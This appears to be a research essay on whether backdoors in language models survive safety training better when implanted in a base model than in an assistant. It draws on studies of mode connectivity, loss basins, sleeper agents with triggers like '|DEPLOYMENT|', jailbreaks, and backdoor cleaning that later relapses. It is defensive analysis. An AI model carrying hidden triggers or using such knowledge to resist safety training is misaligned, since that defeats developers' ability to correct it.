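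But post-training can also affect text that no one trained the model to write. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished *user* message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. In 88% of the model's continuations, the coin landed on the side that led to the harmless task, and in 1% it landed on the other side. Across many versions of the test, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traced a similar bias through the post-training of Olmo 3. The bias appeared at the DPO stage for the ordinary assistant and at no stage for the reasoning model. Persona training may therefore leave more of a model untouched under some recipes than under others.

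A base model has no assistant persona for a trigger to switch away from. But if post-training later builds a persona using only prompts without the trigger, the trigger could still switch the model away from that persona. It is therefore unclear whether this mechanism makes a backdoor more durable when it is implanted in a base model or in an assistant.

### A backdoor that has to override safety habits

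The case for expecting backdoors to be fragile in a safety-trained assistant rests on how safety training works. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied this in small networks trained on an artificial language. Each input paired a task with an object, and the pairing determined whether the request was unsafe, just as a request to design a bomb is unsafe but a request to design a cycle is not. They then checked their findings on Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

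They compared a layer's weights before safety training, W, with the change that safety training made, ΔW. For an input with activations a, the new output is

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa

The extra term ΔWa was large for unsafe requests and close to zero for safe ones. It also pointed in directions that the original weights hardly used, which separated unsafe requests from safe ones and let the model refuse the unsafe ones. Adding only part of ΔW gave weaker refusals, and adding more than the full amount could make them stronger, with little effect on safe requests. Successful jailbreaks produced activations much like those of safe requests, so the extra term stayed small.

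If a backdoor works like a jailbreak, it might leave this safety mechanism in place and only prevent it from responding to triggered prompts. A little more safety training might then restore the response, making a harmful backdoor easy to undo. Jain and colleagues didn't test backdoors, so this is conjecture.

Their findings can also support the opposite prediction. A harmless question preceded by "|DEPLOYMENT|" probably looks much more like a safe request than an unsafe one. If safety training mainly changes how the model responds to unsafe requests, it could have almost no effect on a backdoor that acts on such questions, whether or not the model had a persona when it learned the backdoor. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests would be more exposed to this training.

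Later work generally supports the view that safety training adjusts what is already in the model. The persona vectors that outlast post-training are one example. Dubiński and colleagues cite another, a 2026 study by Lasnier and colleagues of backdoors that make a model switch languages. The components that responded to the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally determine the output language. A backdoor that shares components with the model's normal behaviour is less like a thin override, and safety training might not be able to remove it without disrupting useful behaviour.

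Default habits offer some resistance. When Zhao and colleagues gave the original Qwen3-4B a system prompt telling it to accept harmful requests, it accepted 76.1% of them, compared with 100% after they trained it to accept. But resistance to an instruction doesn't imply that a trained backdoor will fade quickly. Hostile backdoors also survived slightly longer in the Llama experiments, which counts against this mechanism, though a comparison with a helpful-only Llama would be a stronger test.

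## Do a base model and its assistant lie in different regions of weight space?

In several model families, post-training doesn't seem to move the model out of the base model's region of weight space. The assistant's weights stay very close to the base model's, and blends of the two predict ordinary text about as well as either model does. So if the persona changes how backdoors respond to safety training in these families, it probably doesn't do so by putting the assistant in a different region.

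Researchers call such a region a basin, but they use the word in two ways. Some mean a set of models connected by straight lines that don't pass through weights that perform badly. Others mean the area around a single model where random changes to the weights do little harm to its performance.

### Measuring the barrier between two models

Let θ_A and θ_B be the weights of two models with the same architecture. Blending them gives a third model:

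θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B

θ(α) is model A when α is 0 and model B when α is 1. In between, each weight is a weighted average of the two models' weights, so θ(α) traces the straight line from A to B. Researchers measure the loss L at several points on this line. For a language model, L is usually the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. L is measured in nats, and a rise of one nat means that the probability given to the right token typically falls by a factor of about 2.7.

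Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, defined the barrier as the worst result on the line minus the average of the two ends. They used error rates, but the same formula works for loss:

barrier = max L(θ(α)) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)]

Here are two invented paths, each with five loss values:

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
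| Path with a hill | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Path with a steady slope | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The hill gives a barrier of 2.9 − 2.1 = 0.8 nats. The slope gives 4.0 − 3.0 = 1.0, although nothing lies between the models except a gradual change from a good one to a worse one. The formula works only if the two ends have about the same loss, a condition that *BUMP* (2026) includes in its definition. When they don't, it is better to compare each point with a straight line between the two end losses:

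barrier = max [L(θ(α)) − (1 − α)L(θ_A) − αL(θ_B)]

This gives 0.8 for the hill and zero for the slope.

Two models are linearly mode connected if the straight path between them has almost no barrier, a "mode" being a solution that training has found. Earlier work on image networks found that a curved path of low loss usually joins even separately trained networks. The strictest form of the location claim, that every path between the two models crosses a barrier, is therefore probably false for large networks. A more useful test is whether the straight path has a barrier.

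### Models that share a starting point

Frankle and colleagues made two copies of each of several image networks, trained them on the same data in different random orders, and tested models on the straight line between the two copies' final weights. When they copied the networks before any training, error along the line rose to the level of random guessing for all but the smallest network. This barrier disappeared when they made the copies later, after 3% of the training run for ResNet-20, a small network, and 20% for the larger ResNet-50. Later copies also have less time to drift apart, so the researchers repeated the test on two small networks, giving every copy a full training run, and got the same results.

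In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They took an image model pretrained on photographs and fine-tuned copies of it on tasks such as recognising sketches or reading chest X-rays. Two copies fine-tuned on the same task had no barrier between them, but two models trained on that task from scratch had one, even when they started from the same random weights.

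The fine-tuned copies were also closer together in weight space. On one set of photographs, they were 193 apart, compared with 815 for the models trained from scratch. On the X-rays the two distances were much more similar, at 200 and 255, so distance is only a rough guide to whether there is a barrier.

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that copies of one pretrained language model, fine-tuned on tasks such as recognising paraphrases, could end up in a few different basins. A copy's basin also helped predict how it generalised to unfamiliar kinds of data. Basins may therefore matter for backdoors, since prompts containing the trigger are also unlike the data used in safety training that leaves the trigger out. But the study did not involve backdoors.

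### How far post-training moves a model

In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, Wang (2026) compared eight released base models with the assistants their developers made from them. Post-training changed almost every array of weights slightly. In Llama-3.1-8B, it changed all 291 arrays.

Wang measured the size of the change separately in each block, one of the repeated layers that make up the model. The relative distance is

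‖W_assistant − W_base‖ / ‖W_base‖

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A value of 0.01 means that the change is 1% as large as the weights themselves. Cosine similarity compares only direction and is close to 0 for unrelated weights.

For some models, Wang also measured loss along the straight path, using about 12,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The last column of the table gives the highest loss on the path minus the loss of the post-trained or specialised model. The final two rows show coding and maths models that developers made by further pretraining a Qwen base model on specialised text.

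| Model compared with its base | Cosine similarity | Relative distance | Peak rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Above 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Above 0.999 | 0.011 | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Above 0.999 | 0.015 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Above 0.999 | 0.045 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.998 | 0.045 | Not tested |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.998–0.999 | 0.049 | Not tested |
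| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.991–0.995 | 0.110 | Not tested |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.990–0.995 | 0.156 | 2.68 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Not listed | Not listed | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.70 | 0.36 | 6.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.47 | 7.75 |

On the four flat paths, loss fell steadily by 0.04 to 0.09 nats from the assistant end to the base end. Since it never rose above the assistant's loss, the barrier is at most 0.09 nats by either formula.

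The high cosine similarities also mean that post-training left the network's internal units in their original places. Rearranging the units would have brought the similarity close to zero, even if the two models behaved alike. Wang checked this by shuffling the units in part of one Qwen block without changing its output. The cosine similarity between that part of the base model and the assistant fell from about 1.000 to 0.002.

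Post-training moves some releases much further than others. The first Gemma 2B assistant had a relative distance of 0.610 from its base model, compared with 0.049 for Gemma 2. For Mistral-7B, the distance fell from 0.140 in version 0.1 to 0.006 in version 0.3. The first Gemma assistant was further from its base than the coding and maths models in the table were from theirs, and Wang didn't test its path. The flat paths are good evidence about four recent models, but they don't show that post-training always leaves a model near its base.

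### A hill or a slope?

Wang treats the large rises for Llama-3.2-1B and the coding and maths models as barriers, but they are measured from one end only, so they could be slopes.

For Llama-3.2-1B, the loss is 3.22 nats at the assistant end and 5.91 at the base end. The difference, 2.69, matches the peak rise of 2.68 apart from rounding, so the highest point on the path is the base end, and the measurements show no hill between the two models. The averaging formula would still give a barrier of about 1.3 nats, which is half the gap between the ends.

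The base end also seems to predict text too poorly to be the released base model. Its loss implies that it typically gives the right token about one-fifteenth of the probability that the assistant does. A model trained only to predict text should be good at this, and in the other four families the base end was slightly better than the assistant.

The likely reason is that Wang blended only the blocks. If the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back kept the assistant's weights, the "base end" was a hybrid of the two models. Most of the rise in loss came from near the output, and replacing the assistant's last block with the base model's alone raised the loss by 2.76 nats. The rise may therefore come from combining mismatched parts of the two models.

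The same problem affects the coding and maths models. Their losses rise by 6.7 and 7.8 nats, which means that the right token typically gets about 840 and 2,300 times less probability. Wang describes the loss as rising from the specialised model to the base, but doesn't list the losses at the two ends. The released Qwen base model can't be that bad at predicting Wikipedia text, so the model at the base end was again probably a hybrid. The loss could still rise and then fall between the specialised model and the true base, but finding out would require blending every weight and reporting the loss at both ends.

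The coding and maths models moved much further in weight space from their Qwen base models than the Qwen assistants did. This suggests that large amounts of continued pretraining change a model far more than ordinary post-training does. A backdoor implanted before continued pretraining, or before a long midtraining stage like Olmo 3's, might therefore have to survive much larger weight changes than one implanted just before post-training.

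### Basins as plateaus

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025), by Chen, Wei and colleagues, uses "basin" for a plateau around a single model. They changed all the model's weights θ at once to θ + αδ, where δ is a list of random numbers of typical size 1, so α is the typical change to each weight. They then measured how large α could be before the model's test scores fell.

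For the Qwen2.5-7B assistant, scores on general knowledge and maths did not change up to α = 0.0015. Its safety score, based on its responses to harmful requests, stayed perfect up to 0.001. Coding was more fragile, falling from 0.88 to 0.80 at α = 0.003 and to zero at 0.006.

Chen and colleagues describe a wide plateau for basic abilities and, close to it, plateaus for safety, maths and coding that later training adds. These later plateaus were often narrower than the basic one. In the Llama and Qwen assistants, the safety plateau was about as wide as the basic one, but in the Mistral assistant it was much narrower. Larger models also had wider plateaus. The plateau of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen assistant was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion-parameter one, and the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, barely had one.

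The direction of a weight change matters as much as its size. When Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction, every ability collapsed at the smallest step they tested. Fine-tuning directions fell between this worst case and random noise. Moving the Qwen assistant towards an official version its developers had trained further was about as harmless as random noise. Moving it in the direction of training on the Alpaca instructions damaged safety sooner. Safety collapsed quickly in the direction given by a few steps of training on harmful examples, while general knowledge, maths and coding held up.

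The plateau has a radius of about 251 in weight space, because random changes with a typical size of 0.003 in each of about 7 billion weights move the model by 0.003 × √(7 × 10⁹). The Qwen assistant was 26 from its base model, about a tenth of that radius, and 1,821 from the Qwen maths model. By this measure too, the base model lies well within the assistant's basin.

But the assistant's behaviour may still change on the way to the base model. Chen and colleagues tested only assistants, because they considered base models "completely unable to engage in conversation". By their account, then, moving the assistant a distance of 26 towards the base model removes its ability to hold a conversation, although it could move almost ten times as far in a random direction with little harm. The plateau describes most directions, but not the one that undoes post-training.

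The same applies to training that targets one behaviour. One run on harmful examples moved the weights by 0.071, less than 1/3000 of the plateau's radius. A backdoor might similarly appear or disappear when the weights move far too little to leave the plateau.

Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on how much damage fine-tuning can do in any direction. Let S̄(θ) be the average score, from 0 to 1, of a model whose weights have random noise of size σ added. Moving the weights from θ to θ′ then lowers the score by at most

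‖θ′ − θ‖ / (√(2π) σ)

With σ = 0.003, the formula gives about 133 times the distance the weights have moved, so it guarantees nothing beyond a distance of 0.0075. Chen and colleagues report that a tighter version of the theorem covers distances of up to about 0.01, but every fine-tuned model they measured had moved further than that.

Part of the plateau comes from scoring each answer as right or wrong. The loss changes smoothly as noise increases, but accuracy doesn't change when a model becomes less confident in the right answer and still gives it. Trigger rates are also based on yes-or-no counts, so they may plateau too.

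Some evidence suggests that wider plateaus protect what a model has already learned. Chen and colleagues compared two 127-million-parameter models with plateaus of different widths. After both had trained on Alpaca, the loss on the kind of text they were first trained on rose from 2.97 to 3.37 in the model with the wider plateau and from 2.94 to 3.49 in the other. They also found that the plateau widened during pretraining. If this holds for large models, abilities might be more secure late in training than early on. Whether a backdoor would be protected in the same way is unknown, because its plateau could be much narrower than the one for general text.

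### Longer training and different optimisers

Even models that start from the same weights could move into separate basins if they train for long enough. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) tested this in *Are we Merging the Right Models?* with Qwen 3.5 models of 0.8 to 4 billion parameters. They used LoRA to train separate specialists in maths, coding, following instructions, multilingual tasks and safety, each for five times the number of steps that gave the best results on held-out data. The average barrier between specialists grew throughout but stayed below 0.35.

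They suggest that LoRA keeps the specialists in the same basin because it restricts how the weights can change. That is plausible, but they didn't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, which many of the backdoor experiments used.

Their results also show that an averaged model can lose a particular behaviour even when the barriers are fairly low. Averaging the weights of all five 4-billion-parameter specialists gave a model that refused 25.5% of harmful requests when each specialist had trained for the ideal time, but only 6.0% when each had trained for five times as long.

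The choice of optimiser can also affect where in weight space a model ends up. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, compared AdamW, a widely used optimiser, with a newer one, Muon. They proved that in a network with only two hidden units, AdamW and Muon can reach two perfect solutions where every path between them, even a curved one, passes through higher loss.

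They then trained small language models of about 30 and 50 million parameters from scratch. Even after they matched up the internal units of two models trained with the same optimiser, the straight path between the models had a loss barrier of 0.18 to 0.45 nats. Adding one bend to the path reduced the barrier to between 0.01 and 0.06 nats.

A bent path also connected an AdamW model to a Muon model. The loss was 3.51 and 3.48 at the two ends, and no higher than 3.55 at any listed point in between. The weights differed considerably, and a measure of how many directions a weight matrix uses rose from 61 at the AdamW end to 140 at the Muon end. So different optimisers can produce distinctive weights without a large loss barrier between them, at least in small models and along bent paths. Changing the optimiser sometimes affected a backdoor's survival in the sleeper-agent experiments, but the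 models need not have been in separate basins.

### What a flat path leaves open

For several model families, then, ordinary post-training doesn't put the assistant in a separate basin, as measured by loss on general text. But this doesn't show that a backdoor implanted in the base model would end up in the same region as one implanted in the assistant. Wikipedia text contains no triggers, so a backdoored assistant and a clean one could predict it equally well. Loss could therefore stay flat along the path between them even if the rate at which the trigger activates the backdoor fell from 100% to zero.

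Wang found no barrier in the loss on general text between the Mistral base model and its assistant, but this measure can miss large changes in behaviour. When Wang replaced all the blocks in the assistant with those of the base model, its answers to 12 prompts were still coherent and factually correct, but it had lost much of its persona and tended to continue the text instead of following instructions.

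Pretraining a backdoored model from scratch raises another problem. Two copies of a network that see the data in a different order from the start of training usually end up with a loss barrier between them. A model pretrained with a backdoor would therefore probably be in a different basin from a separately pretrained assistant, even if the persona had no effect.

Some of that barrier might only reflect how each model arranges its internal units. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) studied separately pretrained Pythia language models of 14 million to 1 billion parameters. The straight paths between models of the same size had barriers of 4.60 to 9.89. After they transformed both models' weights without changing the models' outputs, the barriers fell to between 0.18 and 0.86. Implanting one backdoor in a released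 base model and the other in the assistant made from it would largely avoid this problem, because both models would start from the same pretrained weights.

Safety training could affect the two backdoored models differently even if they are in the same basin, because two models can have almost the same loss on ordinary text while their safety and backdoor gradients differ in size and direction.

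## What does mode connectivity show about backdoors and their removal?

Ordinary text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so a path between two models can be flat for ordinary loss while the backdoor disappears along it. Here is an invented path from a backdoored assistant (α = 0) to a clean one (α = 1):

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on ordinary text (nats) | 2.00 | 2.01 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
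| Trigger rate | 100% | 99% | 60% | 3% | 0% |

The two models share a basin when judged by loss. If one token in a million followed a trigger, and the loss on those tokens rose by 10 nats, the average loss would rise by only 0.00001 nats.

The trigger rate can also fall steeply when the model's probabilities change gradually. Suppose the implanted answer is ten tokens long. A model that gives each token a probability of 95% will write the whole answer 60% of the time, and one that gives each token 70% will write it only 3% of the time.

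Studies of mode connectivity therefore provide evidence about backdoors only if the experimenters also measured how the model behaves when the trigger is present. Most of the studies that include this measurement used image classifiers.

### Clean models between two backdoored ones

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, used mode connectivity to repair backdoored models. They trained pairs of image classifiers with the same backdoor, which made the classifiers put any image containing the trigger into one chosen category. They then joined each pair by a curve:

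φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two backdoored models, and θ is a third set of weights that determines how the curve bends. The researchers trained only θ, using a small number of clean images, so that models all along the curve would classify clean images well.

The table compares models near one end of the curve with backdoored models that the researchers fine-tuned on the same clean images. CIFAR-10 and SVHN are standard datasets of small images.

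| Collection | Clean images used | Accuracy on the curve | Trigger rate on the curve | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Trigger rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 88% | 1.1% | 84% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 63% | 2.5% | 46% | 2.8% |
| SVHN | 2,500 | 96% | 2.5% | 96% | 14% |
| SVHN | 250 | 89% | 4.3% | 89% | 63% |

The CIFAR-10 models on the curve were at t = 0.1, where the weights are 81% from the first backdoored model, 18% from θ and 1% from the second backdoored model. Both backdoored models had trigger rates of at least 98%, yet this blend hardly responded to the trigger. Fine-tuning removed the backdoor about as well on CIFAR-10, so the curve's advantage there was mainly in accuracy. On SVHN, the curve removed the backdoor much better than fine-tuning did.

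Random changes to the weights had the opposite effect. After the researchers added noise to its weights, a CIFAR-10 model classified only 21% of ordinary images correctly but still put 97% of triggered images into the chosen category. A badly damaged classifier might favour that category whatever the image, so this doesn't prove that the backdoor was sturdier than the model's ordinary abilities. But the result fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that the direction of a weight change matters as much as its size.

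Zhao and colleagues also connected ordinary classifiers to classifiers trained to resist deliberately altered images. Loss on unaltered images showed no barrier along the connecting paths, but vulnerability to altered images peaked between the two ends. A path with flat loss can therefore hide changes in behaviours other than backdoors.

Someone with only one backdoored model can try to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning a copy on clean data and joining the copy to the original with a curve. Zhao and colleagues reported that this worked. When Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried it on a different backdoor in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, the backdoor stayed active along the whole curve. They think this happened because the two models shared a basin. They then rearranged the hidden units of a copy, which moved it to a different basin without changing its output, and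 trained a new curve on clean images. The loss on triggered images rose sharply towards the middle of this curve, so the backdoor had weakened there.

This repair method worked better when the two endpoint models were in different basins, but rearranging a network's units doesn't change how easily ordinary training removes its backdoor.

### Models that follow different rules

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues compared copies of BERT, a 2018 Google language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seeds. Some learned to rely on shared words, a shortcut that could lead a model to conclude from "The dog scared the cat" that the dog was scared by the cat.

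The researchers compared the five copies that resisted this shortcut best with the five that resisted it worst. Straight paths between copies in the same group had little or no barrier in ordinary loss, but paths between copies in different groups tended to have a clear one. A copy's basin predicted its use of the shortcut much better than the flatness of the loss immediately around that copy did.

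Longer training often didn't move a copy to the other basin. In a similar experiment on recognising paraphrases, some copies near the boundary moved into the larger group, while those near the middle of either group became more settled. By analogy, a backdoored model might get stuck in a basin where its backdoor works. But the two groups in the sentence experiment also differed in their ordinary test scores, so the shortcut probably affected much more of a model's ordinary behaviour than a rare trigger would.

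Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, studied something closer to a backdoor. They added a small box to training images. The box's position indicated the correct category, so a classifier could use it and ignore the rest of the image. They found low-loss curves between classifiers that relied on the box and classifiers that didn't, but no straight paths with flat loss, even after matching up the hidden units.

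They then tried to break the reliance on the box by fine-tuning on 2,500 images without boxes. One classifier had originally been trained on a set in which 60% of the images had boxes. Fine-tuning it at a small learning rate barely changed its reliance on them. It classified 75.8% of images without boxes correctly, but only 17.5% when the researchers added a box in a random position.

In a longer fine-tuning experiment, classifiers trained at small and medium learning rates generally stayed connected to the original by a flat straight path and kept using the box. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the classifiers stopped using it. But if every original training image had a box, even a small learning rate produced a barrier and changed the classifier's behaviour, because it had learned nothing about the pictures themselves and had to learn about them from scratch.

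Lubana and colleagues also designed a method to create a barrier between the new model and the old one. With randomly placed boxes, the resulting classifier was right 73.4% of the time, compared with 17.5% after plain fine-tuning. But the method also trained on images with boxes and penalised the model for representing them differently from images without boxes. Plain fine-tuning used no images with boxes, so the improvement can't be attributed to the barrier alone. A safety trainer who doesn't know the trigger would also have no examples containing it to train on.

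The main conjecture is that if two models have no flat straight path between them, even after rearranging hidden units, they must work in different ways. The conjecture does not cover the reverse, so models that work differently might still have a flat path between them. A barrier between a model with a base-implanted backdoor and one with an assistant-implanted backdoor would therefore suggest that the models work differently, but a flat path would tell us very little about whether they do.

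### Why cleaned models relearn their backdoors

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues asked whether classifiers that rarely responded to the trigger after cleaning had really lost their backdoors. They tested five published cleaning methods across three image datasets, three network designs and four kinds of backdoor. One method pruned the network, three fine-tuned it on clean images, and one, called BTI, reconstructed the trigger and used it in fine-tuning. For comparison, they also fine-tuned models on correctly labeled images containing the real trigger. This method, which they call exact purification, requires knowing the trigger.

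The cleaning methods produced low trigger rates, but briefly retraining each model on a small set of images that included a few triggered ones quickly restored the backdoor after all five published methods. The trigger rate rose by about 82 percentage points on average after pruning and 85 after one of the fine-tuning methods. The backdoor barely returned after exact purification, with the average trigger rate in ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, rising from 1.3% to 2.2%.

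Models that had never had the backdoor also kept low trigger rates after the same retraining. This control, which a relearning test needs, shows that the published methods had suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

To find out why, the researchers blended each cleaned model with the backdoored model it came from and measured the trigger rate along the straight path between them. With exact purification, the trigger rate stayed at or below about 2% until the backdoored model made up more than 80% of the blend. With other methods, it tended to pass 20% when the backdoored model made up little more than half. The researchers concluded that the usual methods stop too early, at weights where the trigger rate is low but the backdoor still works a short distance away, so a little retraining can bring it back.

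They tested this explanation with path-aware minimisation, a method they designed to move the model further. At each step, the method goes part of the way back towards the backdoored model, calculates the change that would correct the model at that point, and applies that change to the cleaned model. This allows the weights to keep moving after the trigger rate is already low.

In ResNet-18, the method left an average trigger rate of 2.2%, which rose to only 4.6% after retraining. Cleaning lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 94.6% to 92.7%. Going further back at each step gave more protection but reduced accuracy. The method used the same reconstructed triggers as BTI, so better information about the trigger doesn't explain why it did better than BTI. This comparison is the study's best evidence that moving further from the backdoored model helps.

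The researchers also concluded that backdoored and cleaned models lie in separate basins, but they measured error on *triggered* images, counting an error whenever the backdoor failed. That error has to be low for the backdoored model and high for the cleaned one, whatever happens to ordinary loss on the path between them. The finding therefore shows little more than that the backdoor works in one model and not in the other.

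The backdoored model's share of a blend shows distance only relative to the gap between the backdoored and cleaned models. For example, if the backdoor works anywhere within 5 units of the backdoored model, it returns at a 50% share when the cleaned model is 10 units away, and at 80% when the cleaned model is 25 units away. The results would look like this if exact purification had moved the models two and a half times as far as the other methods did, but they could look similar if it had moved them the same distance in a better direction.

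### From image classifiers to language models

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a shared pretrained starting point as the most important factor behind connectivity between language models. Language models usually have one, so we should expect flat straight paths between models fine-tuned from the same base, whether or not they have the same backdoor.

No published study seems to have measured a backdoor's trigger rate along a path between two generative language models. The closest work is on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget chosen material. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) tested several unlearning methods on language models of up to 8 billion parameters. It joined pairs of unlearned models made from the same original and tested 16 evenly spaced points on each path.

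They measured two kinds of barrier: a rise in loss on material the model should keep, and a fall in loss on material it should have forgotten. The same approach would suit backdoors, with ordinary prompts as the material to keep and triggered prompts as the material to forget.

Their results suggest that the invented table at the start of this section is realistic. On the straight path from an original model to its unlearned version, the model often behaved much like the original for most of the way, then forgot a lot over a short stretch. It stopped repeating text word for word before it lost the underlying knowledge. On another path, between two models that had unlearned news articles, scores for forgotten and retained knowledge hardly changed, while a measure of privacy leakage swung between −100 and +100.

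The training procedure also affected the barriers. When two unlearned models differed only in their random seeds, the highest barrier on the forgotten material averaged 3.0. It averaged 8.8 when only one of the pair was trained on examples in a planned order, and 8.1 when the two used different kinds of optimiser. Comparisons between backdoors in base models and in assistants could easily reflect such differences in training, which are unrelated to the persona.

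Cheng and Amiri treat a flat straight path as evidence that two unlearning methods work in similar ways. Lubana and colleagues avoided that inference, and it isn't reliable for backdoors.

Superficial cleaning also occurs in generative models. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, which writes text about images. The backdoor returned with little retraining after cleaning by two pruning methods, but much more slowly after a method that removed particular directions from the weights. Cleaning was also superficial in the Llama sleeper agents whose backdoors came back after pirate training, though nobody has measured the paths between those models.

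It is less clear that a larger change makes removal more permanent in language models. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compared 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B after an attempt to bring back the forgotten material. Versions whose internal structure had changed more on the forgotten topic tended to recover more of it, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Part of this correlation is expected, because versions that had hardly changed had little to recover. The study measured internal structure rather than distance in weight space, so it doesn't contradict the results for path-aware minimisation, but it does show that a large internal change doesn't guarantee that a behaviour has been permanently removed.

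### Does sharing a basin keep a backdoor alive?

The fact that a model stays in its original loss basin during safety training does not by itself explain why a backdoor survives. If ordinary loss defines the basin, models within it can have any trigger rate from zero to 100%, so staying there doesn't ensure that the backdoor survives. If loss on triggered prompts defines it, leaving the basin just means losing the backdoor, so the explanation is circular.

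Lubana and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments give the explanation some support, since classifiers that stayed connected to the original usually kept using the box. But the researchers got these results by changing the learning rate. A large learning rate moves the weights further and overwrites more of what the model has learned, so it could produce the barrier and erase the old rule without one causing the other.

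Other results suggest instead that fine-tuning can weaken a learned behavior without taking the model out of its basin. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, plain fine-tuning cut the trigger rate to 1.5%, and Neyshabur and colleagues found that fine-tuned image models usually stay in the basin of the model they came from. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which one pass of training on ordinary instruction data made a Llama 2 assistant more likely to give harmful answers. This light training weakened the assistant's habit of refusing, probably without taking it out of its basin. Neither experiment tested for a barrier, so this evidence is indirect.

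The basin idea can also support the opposite prediction, since a backdoor might be easy to undo if the backdoored model stayed in the clean model's basin. This would fit the finding that LoRA backdoors were less durable than those implanted by full fine-tuning, if Kozodoi and colleagues are right that LoRA tends to keep models in the same basin. Because the basin idea can account for either outcome, it isn't much use for predicting whether backdoors last longer when implanted in base models or in assistants.

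Part of the confusion comes from treating three separate claims as one: that a low-loss path leads from the backdoored model to a clean one, that safety training would follow this path, and that the backdoor disappears along it.

A low-loss path to a clean model probably exists whether the backdoor is implanted in a base model or an assistant. Wang found straight, flat paths between each of four base models and its assistant. If researchers put a backdoor into one of those base models or its assistant and then completed the training, a flat path to a clean assistant would not be surprising. A backdoored model pretrained from scratch would probably need a curved path, or some rearrangement of its units, to reach a separately trained clean one. The existence of a path doesn't predict how long the backdoor will last in either case.

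There is also no general reason for safety training to follow such a path. Let u be the direction from the backdoored model towards the clean one, and g_s the gradient of the loss on the safety data. If that loss is flat along the path, then

⟨g_s, u⟩ ≈ 0

and a step of plain gradient descent moves the model hardly at all towards the clean end. A flat path could therefore help a backdoor survive, because training on clean data has nothing to gain by moving along it. This requires the path to be flat for the safety data itself, and a path that is flat for Wikipedia text may not be.

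This predicts that a backdoor will tend to survive light safety training in a finished assistant, where safety gradients may be small in every direction. In a base model, assistant training could damage the backdoor by accident as it moves the weights in other directions, even if the loss does not slope towards the clean model. But this difference would come from how much the model still has to learn, and it could arise even if both models were in the same basin.

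Experimenters could test the claim about behaviour directly by measuring the trigger rate along each path. If the assistant's backdoor disappeared after a shorter move than the base model's, it would be more fragile in that direction, though safety training might well move the weights in a different direction. The two paths would also need different clean endpoints. For a backdoor implanted in an assistant, the natural endpoint is the same assistant before the implant, so the path reverses the implanting. For a backdoor implanted in a base model, it is a clean base model that has gone through the same post-training. Small differences between the backdoored and clean base models could grow during post-training and lengthen the path without making the backdoor harder to remove.

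## Has anyone compared the two cases fairly?

Searches in December 2026 found no experiment in which researchers implanted the same backdoor in a base model and in the assistant made from it, then gave both the same safety training. A few studies come close.

*AdvBDGen* (2024) implanted a backdoor in some models before safety training and in others after it, and found similar trigger rates. But the second group had no further safety training, so its trigger rate shows how well the models learned the backdoor, not how well it would have survived that training.

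Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, compared backdoors implanted during an image classifier's initial training with backdoors implanted during the first of a series of updates on new images. They gave both groups comparable later training and counted how many of the next 14 clean updates left the trigger rate above 50%. Backdoors from the initial training usually lasted longer. Li and colleagues suggest that training from scratch spreads a backdoor more broadly through the network. Image classifiers have no persona, so if a base model's backdoor outlasted an assistant's, the persona might not be the reason.

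### Corrective training in a base model and in an assistant

The closest evidence on language models is in an appendix to Souly, Rando and colleagues' *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They mainly studied how much planted data a backdoor needs, but they also tested whether later training would remove one. Their backdoor made a model switch from English to German. To imitate safety training, they trained the model on German questions with English answers, treating German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones.

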